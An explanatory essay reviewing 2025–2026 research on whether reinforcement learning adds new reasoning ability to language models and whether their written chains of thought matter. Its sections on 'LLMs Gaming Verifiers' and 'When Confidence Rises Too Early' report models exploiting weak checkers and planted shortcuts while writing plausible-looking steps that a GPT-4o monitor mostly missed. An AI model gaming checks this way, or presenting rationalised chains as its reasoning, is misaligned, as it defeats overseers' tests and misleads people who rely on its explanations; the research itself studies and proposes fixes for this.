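In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations on the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and the same 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model generated solutions, without further training, and measured how much of this gain each change recovered.

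They first tried power sampling, which favours solutions to which the base model assigns a high probability as a whole. On MATH-500, it scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature. On AIME, it did no better overall than greedy decoding, and the share of solutions that ended without an answer rose from 12% to 22%. The base model's most probable solutions to these harder problems apparently weren't much better than its other ones.

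Next, they replaced some of the base model's tokens with the trained model's. Both models read the text so far, and at each position the program compared their most probable next tokens. It used the trained model's token if the two differed, and otherwise let the base model sample as usual. The two differed at about 4% of positions, and those replacements recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). The method also recovered most or all of the gain on MATH-500 for this model, a larger Qwen model and a Llama model.

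Only four per cent of the text is borrowed, but each borrowed token influences everything the base model writes after it. Its solutions grew from about 3,250 tokens to 6,200, nearly the length of the trained model's.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright", so the researchers tested how much of the gain came from that word alone.

| Base model's solutions | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
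| Unchanged | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| With the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| With "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| *Trained model, for comparison* | *19.3%* | *40.0%* |

The opening recovered 35% of the gain, and the later tokens added another 5.2 points. The third row rules out one simple explanation for those points, that the base model just needed to stop sampling at random where it was unsure. Most of the benefit came from the particular tokens the trained model chose.

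Those tokens are hard to summarise. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Opening and pause words such as "Wait", and the prefix "Re", made up less than 3%. Some of these came at useful moments. In one solution, the trained model wrote "Wait" after the base model had added two counts to get 809, and the text that followed was about whether anything had been counted twice.

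Simple rules couldn't imitate this. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the base model was about to start a new section right after a formula, which lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the five most probable tokens, and all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses the word nearly six times per solution. A pause in the wrong place can interrupt reasoning that was going well, so the word is useful only if there is some way of determining when to write it.

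Part of that information is already in the base model. A classifier using only the base model's confidence in its next token could identify the positions where training had changed the probabilities most. Given one such position and one ordinary one, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. The base model is unsure at the positions that training changes most, but it often doesn't choose the right token there. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore count somewhat against the idea that reinforcement learning teaches only when to take a step, because it also teaches the model which step to take.

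### Keeping the variety

Reinforcement learning makes a model's solutions more alike. Among 16 solutions to the same problem, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2, and the base model with borrowed tokens 9.7. Zhang and colleagues sampled hundreds of solutions per problem to see how much this variety helps.

| Method | 4B model, pass@1 | 4B model, pass@256 | 8B model, pass@1 | 8B model, pass@256 |
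|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% | 19.8% | 68.3% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% | 28.3% | 66.8% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 67.5% | 27.2% | 72.5% |

In the first two rows, the base model is level with the trained model or slightly ahead at k = 256, as Yue and colleagues found. But the combination solved more problems than either model alone. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it led the trained model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval: 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Mixing whole solutions from the two models didn't have this effect. When the researchers used the trained model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest, pass@256 was only 61.5%.

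The trained model's choices are therefore more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, because training also reduced the variety of its answers. This weakens the argument that if the base model catches up at large k, RLVR adds nothing. It doesn't prove that RLVR created new solutions, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also scored only final answers, and 256 random guesses would include the correct answer to an AIME problem 23% of the time. Checking the reasoning chains could change the ranking of the three methods. The comparison also ignores the extra compute the combination needs to run two models for every token.

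### Why "Alright" did less here

In the cue experiments, a fixed opening brought base models about level with their trained versions, while here "Alright" recovered only 35% of the gain. Competition problems probably require more good decisions after the opening than most MATH-500 problems do. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also found that starting with "Alright" and a comma brought Qwen3-14B level with its trained version on AIME 2024.

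Their set-up differed in several other ways. The base model had 14 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, so it may have been better at continuing from a good start. Solutions could run to 31,744 tokens instead of 8,192, which leaves more room for the long reasoning that the opening sets off. The training for Qwen3-14B used MATH, whereas Zhang and colleagues used harder problems. Training on harder problems may teach a model more that an opening can't replace. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know which matters most.

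### What "new" can mean

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in the strictest sense the base model can already produce any solution the trained model finds. A useful definition of new ability therefore has to limit the number of attempts.

The small number of borrowed tokens also doesn't settle whether reinforcement adds ability or brings it out. Suppose a solution depends on 40 decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will get all 40 right about once in a trillion attempts. In a 6,000-token solution, 40 decisions of one token each make up less than 1% of the text. Two models can therefore agree on almost every token and still differ greatly in which problems they solve.

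If a model counts as having an ability when it can succeed in a realistic number of attempts, most of the gains in these experiments come from unused ability. The base models reach the same answers in a few hundred attempts or fewer, and often with a better prompt. Wen and colleagues' result on AIME 2025 is an exception if their judge is reliable, because 1,024 attempts didn't close the gap. The invented calculations are a borderline case, since the models could do each step but seldom all of them in a row. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, but the difference matters to someone who needs the answer, who can use a model that succeeds 60% of the time but not one that fails 128 times.

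Under this standard, the result also depends on the checker. Hundreds of attempts by the base model can replace training if a reliable checker can pick out the correct ones. The reliability that training adds matters much more when no such checker is available.

### From small models to large ones

Wen and colleagues note that most studies of RLVR use models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the amount of computation that open projects use. Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model learned from about 470,000 of its own solutions, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a far larger base model and learned from about 5.3 million.

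Larger scale could shift the results in either direction. A stronger base model has more ability to bring out, which would make reinforcement learning look more like elicitation. Longer training on more varied tasks gives a model more chances to find something new, but also more time for its answers to become less varied. Leading models also learn from tasks in which they use tools and respond to the results over many turns. Yue and colleagues suggest that such training might overcome the limits they found.

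The results from small models are good evidence of how RLVR works on small models and of mistakes to avoid when measuring its effect, but they can't establish how much of a leading commercial model's ability was already in its base model. Finding out would require sampling that base model thousands of times on hard problems and checking every chain, and commercial developers seldom release their base models. DeepSeek has released both R1-Zero and its base model, so outside researchers could run the test with those. Problems that require a proof in a computer-checkable form would suit the test best, because a program can check every step and a lucky final answer wouldn't count as a success.

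## Do shallow heuristics survive the training?

Some shallow heuristics survive the training. An outcome reward discourages shortcuts that lead to wrong answers, but a shortcut that satisfies the checker gets the same reward as sound reasoning. Training with a weak checker has even taught models shortcuts they didn't use before. Yet in 2026 trained models produced long mathematical proofs, which they could not have done just by associating questions with answers.

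If trained steps replace heuristics, a model's answer should depend on the steps it writes. Several research groups have tested whether it does.

### Answers that come before the steps

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two measures. The first, causal importance, cuts off the chain of thought after each token and makes the model answer at that point. Let p_k be the probability of the model's eventual answer after k tokens of a chain, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. Then

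causal importance = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model already gives "radon" a probability of 95% before it writes anything, and that probability hardly changes as it writes, the causal importance of what it writes is close to zero.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the chain alone leads to an answer. The researchers deleted the answer from the chain and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. If the two replies matched, the chain counted as sufficient. The test is lenient, since a chain can pass with steps missing.

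RLVR was applied to an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks, including geometry, small sudokus and rotating a grid of numbers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Low causal importance doesn't prove that a chain is useless. If a model does the necessary work in the first tenth of the chain and spends the rest checking it, nine-tenths of the terms in the sum will be near zero. But the researchers also trained the model to answer the same tasks immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version without steps did about five points better on average, so those chains were dispensable. On the other tasks, the version with steps did 18 points better, so the chains were needed there.

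Yu and colleagues think the model learned shortcuts on some of the low-scoring tasks, where its chains shrank to vague plans. That is possible, but the experiments on two-hop questions showed that a network can also do real intermediate steps internally. So a model that doesn't need to write its steps may still be doing them.

Two changes to the training made the chains matter more. The first was to fine-tune the model before RLVR on chains from o3-mini, without the final answers. The researchers tried this on eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been near zero. With 64 examples, causal importance after RLVR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

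The other change, which needed no examples, was to add one of the two measures, sufficiency, to the outcome reward. Both measures rose. A model could earn the sufficiency reward just by copying the question into its chain, so the researchers repeated the measurement with paraphrases of the question removed, and the gain remained. The answers now depended more on the written steps, which makes the answers easier to check, but accuracy was no higher than with the outcome reward alone.

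### Steps a model can do without

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied individual steps in larger open models. Their study is the source of the figure that 30% to 60% of steps have minimal causal effect. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and made the model answer right after it, once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step was necessary, and once with the earlier steps also changed, to test whether it was enough by itself. A step's score is the average size of the two resulting changes in the final answer's probability.

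A step counts as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B.

These figures probably overstate how much of the reasoning has no effect on the answer. The model has to answer immediately after the changed step, so a step that sets up an equation may not affect that answer, even if all the later steps depend on it. Consistent with this, later steps tended to score higher.

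The researchers also deleted steps. Removing the lowest-scoring half largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This test has a similar weakness, because the remaining steps already contain results that the deleted ones may have helped to produce.

A training experiment avoids the problem. The researchers fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of these shortened chains and tested it on new MATH problems, where it had to write everything itself. Accuracy stayed at 88%, and the average chain shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488 (the abstract incorrectly gives the reduction as 66%). A good part of the original text was therefore unnecessary, but unnecessary text isn't a shortcut, and the other steps were very important.

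### Traces from the wrong maze

In most reasoning models, nobody can check every step, because the chains are long and written in ordinary language. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) chose a task where a program could check each step. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before each path, the training text gave a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing every cell it examined.

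For some of the models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze's correct path followed a trace from a different maze. They then trained the models using reinforcement learning with GRPO, where the reward depended only on the path. The table shows each model's results on the kind of maze it had trained on. A trace counts as valid only if every operation in it is correct.

| Training text | Correct paths | Valid traces among these | Correct paths after GRPO | Valid traces among these |
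|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, right traces | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Mazes without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Cave-like mazes, right traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Cave-like mazes, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on loop-free mazes and their paths, without traces, found only 10% of paths. Traces therefore helped a great deal, even when they described the wrong maze. Traces of the wrong maze can't have helped by passing on intermediate results, as in the theory of serial computation. Perhaps they gave the network more positions to compute in, like filler tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than its meaning.

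GRPO raised accuracy by 33 points on the cave-like mazes, while the share of valid traces fell by almost half. On the loop-free mazes, that share rose slightly. Nothing in the reward favoured valid traces, so it is unsurprising that the effect on validity varied.

The result may not extend to every task. In Kim and Suzuki's experiments, the network needed the right running parities as intermediate results to learn anything, so irrelevant text couldn't replace them. The validity test is also strict, because one mistake among thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid. But the researchers report largely similar results from fine-tuning a pretrained model, Qwen3 8B, so the effect isn't limited to tiny networks trained from scratch.

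In *Position* (2025), the same group argues against treating intermediate tokens as a record of thinking. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models may rely on "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the written tokens make a good continuation more likely without describing how the model finds it. The maze results are consistent with this hypothesis but don't test retrieval directly.

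### A rule or a list?

Outcome rewards can also teach new shortcuts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, told them which ones were heading east, and asked for a rule to explain it, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." A model could instead list the eastbound trains by name. A weak checker that only tests whether a reply sorts the given trains correctly would accept the list.

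To catch replies that list names instead of stating a rule, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same reply again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't.

The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3 used such lists, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the researchers classify as models without RLVR, never did. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. Some lists looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several specific cars, and then named the cars.

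These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so comparing them can't show what causes the shortcut. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model with Olmo 3's method, changing only the checker. With the weak checker, a gap opened during training between the share of replies it accepted and the share that still passed after the objects were renamed. With a checker that renamed the objects, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that a weak checker can cause the shortcut and a better one can prevent it, although the study covers only one kind of task.

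Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, planted shortcuts in their experiments. In one, each mathematics question's number was also its answer. In another, the checker accepted any answer divisible by 5. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO, learned to exploit both shortcuts, and in the first case it did badly once the question numbers no longer matched the answers.

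The chains still looked like normal reasoning. When GPT-4o read them to find the shortcuts, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only about 0.6 out of 1. A method that measured how early the trained model became confident in an answer scored about 0.9. The model had usually reached its answer near the start and then written a plausible route to it. Better-looking steps don't fix this, because the answer comes from a feature of the question regardless of what the chain contains.

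### Right grids, unintended rules

A model can also find a rule that fits its examples but isn't the one the test's designers intended. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models for the resulting grid and for the rule in words.

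With grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of them right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern. The share was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule worked on every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

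The comparison with people is less certain than it looks, because people saw coloured pictures and so had no colour numbers to be misled by. The researchers also couldn't classify the rules behind about 19% of people's right answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's.

When the models saw pictures, the pattern reversed, and o3 described the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Its score therefore understated its grasp of the rules, whereas the high score with numbers came partly from shortcuts.

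*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer models on 400 puzzles from ARC, the older and harder collection on which ConceptARC is based. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether other pairs followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 38% to 58% of them.

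Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five 44% of the time. On 50 newly written puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time, which suggests that familiarity helped with the older ones. But the new puzzles may just be harder, and the researchers haven't formally measured how well people do on them.

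The paper also reports that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its response on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. But a wrong response will nearly always disagree with a right program, so low agreement is expected. The model also couldn't see its earlier program, because each test was a separate conversation.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) added 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each and tested recent open models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. The models may have found rules that worked for only some of the grids, or found the right rule and made mistakes applying it. Even a model that had the right rule and applied it correctly to 90% of grids would solve all ten only 35% of the time.

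The networks also showed internal signs of something more general. In the middle and later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar activations than puzzles with different operations. This remained true when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses this structure to solve the puzzles.

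### Steps kept inside the network

COCONUT, a training method from 2024, gradually replaces written steps with hidden states. The network feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Unlike filler tokens, these states can carry results from one pass to the next, so in principle they allow serial computation.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested whether the hidden steps affect the answer by swapping them between MMLU exam questions. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy hardly changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%. When the researchers instead swapped written steps, which can lead the model directly to a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. Three other models showed a similar contrast. This suggests that the hidden steps had little influence, though the evidence may be weaker for tasks that need long calculations, since many exam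 questions test knowledge.

The researchers then trained COCONUT on data that contained shortcuts. When option C was correct for 75% of the training questions, about 70% of the model's wrong answers on a balanced test were C, compared with about 30% after balanced training. For HotpotQA questions, they added a passage full of details about the right answer. A model trained with these passages scored nearly 100% when the test included them, 13% when it didn't, and almost zero when the passages were about wrong answers.

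These results show that COCONUT doesn't prevent shortcuts, but not that it causes more of them than written steps would. Testing that would require training a model with written steps on the same biased data, and the main text reports no such comparison. The HotpotQA results hint that hidden steps may lead to more shortcuts. After the first round of training, when the model still wrote its steps, misleading passages caused about 20% of errors of this kind. From the second round, when hidden steps were introduced, the figure was close to 100%. But by then the model had also had more training on the biased passages.

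Hidden steps may work better on other tasks. In the original COCONUT experiments, a model using hidden steps scored 97.0% on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, compared with 77.5% for one using written steps.

### Where longer puzzles break the method

A model that has learned a procedure should be able to carry it out for more steps than it did in training. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication problems with the working written out. It was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the model was matching pieces of calculations it had seen. However, GPT-3 learned by imitating worked solutions, without reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving longer problems.

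In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) later tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and ten need 1,023.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. On medium puzzles, reasoning helped, even when both versions could use the same number of tokens. On hard puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both, even when the reasoning models were given the algorithm. As puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens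 left.

As with the tall Blocksworld stacks, accumulating errors could explain part of this. A model that gets each move right 99.7% of the time would solve the eight-disk puzzle in about 47% of attempts and the ten-disk puzzle in about 5%. But such errors wouldn't explain why the models wrote less.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models could write a correct program for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves to solve, in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the procedure, but the program is a textbook example that a model may have memorised, and writing it doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps.

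Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and continued from the resulting position. The model still had trouble at about eight disks, so the length of a single reply can't fully explain the difficulty.

The other puzzle, about pairs of people crossing a river, was seriously flawed. The Apple study used a boat for three people with any number of pairs above three, but the puzzle is unsolvable with that boat and six or more pairs. In the retest, Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take about 200 moves, but had more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do. Difficulty can also depend on whether the same simple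 pattern repeats and how many moves lead to dead ends.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 on don't have the problem. The article gives no new test scores. The study is good evidence about the first generation of reasoning models, but it only weakly supports conclusions about current ones.

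### What a proof rules out

In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

A model can get from Tesla to "radon" by association, without working out that he died at 86, which is radon's atomic number. It can't skip the steps of a proof this way, because they are part of the answer and one bad step can break it. If no solution existed before, the model can't have memorised one either. If a proof takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, with no way to notice mistakes, it will produce a correct proof less than once in a billion attempts. A system that succeeds must either be far more reliable than that or be able to find and repair its errors.

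These results are strong evidence against the idea that trained models can only skip steps. They also show that the collapse on Apple's puzzles didn't reflect a general limit on how long a chain of reasoning can be.

Shallow heuristics may survive the training. A model may use rough associations to decide which step to try next, then discard the attempts that fail. Mathematicians also follow hunches. A proof is valid if each step in the final version holds, regardless of where the idea for that step came from.

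It is also hard to say how much the written chain contributed. Bubeck says that the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without Lean, a program that checks proofs. OpenAI published only a summary of that chain, which two experts rewrote with the help of another model, so outside researchers can't change or remove steps to see which ones the proof depended on. Other systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, use Lean, so their successes are due to both the model and the checker.

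A model that can prove a hard theorem may still use a shortcut on an easier question. Mitchell worries that people also need to trust models outside mathematics, where there is often no reliable way to check each step. A proof checker would reject a faulty step however convincing it looked, but a reader who sees only a fluent explanation may not notice that the model took its answer from the number printed beside the question.
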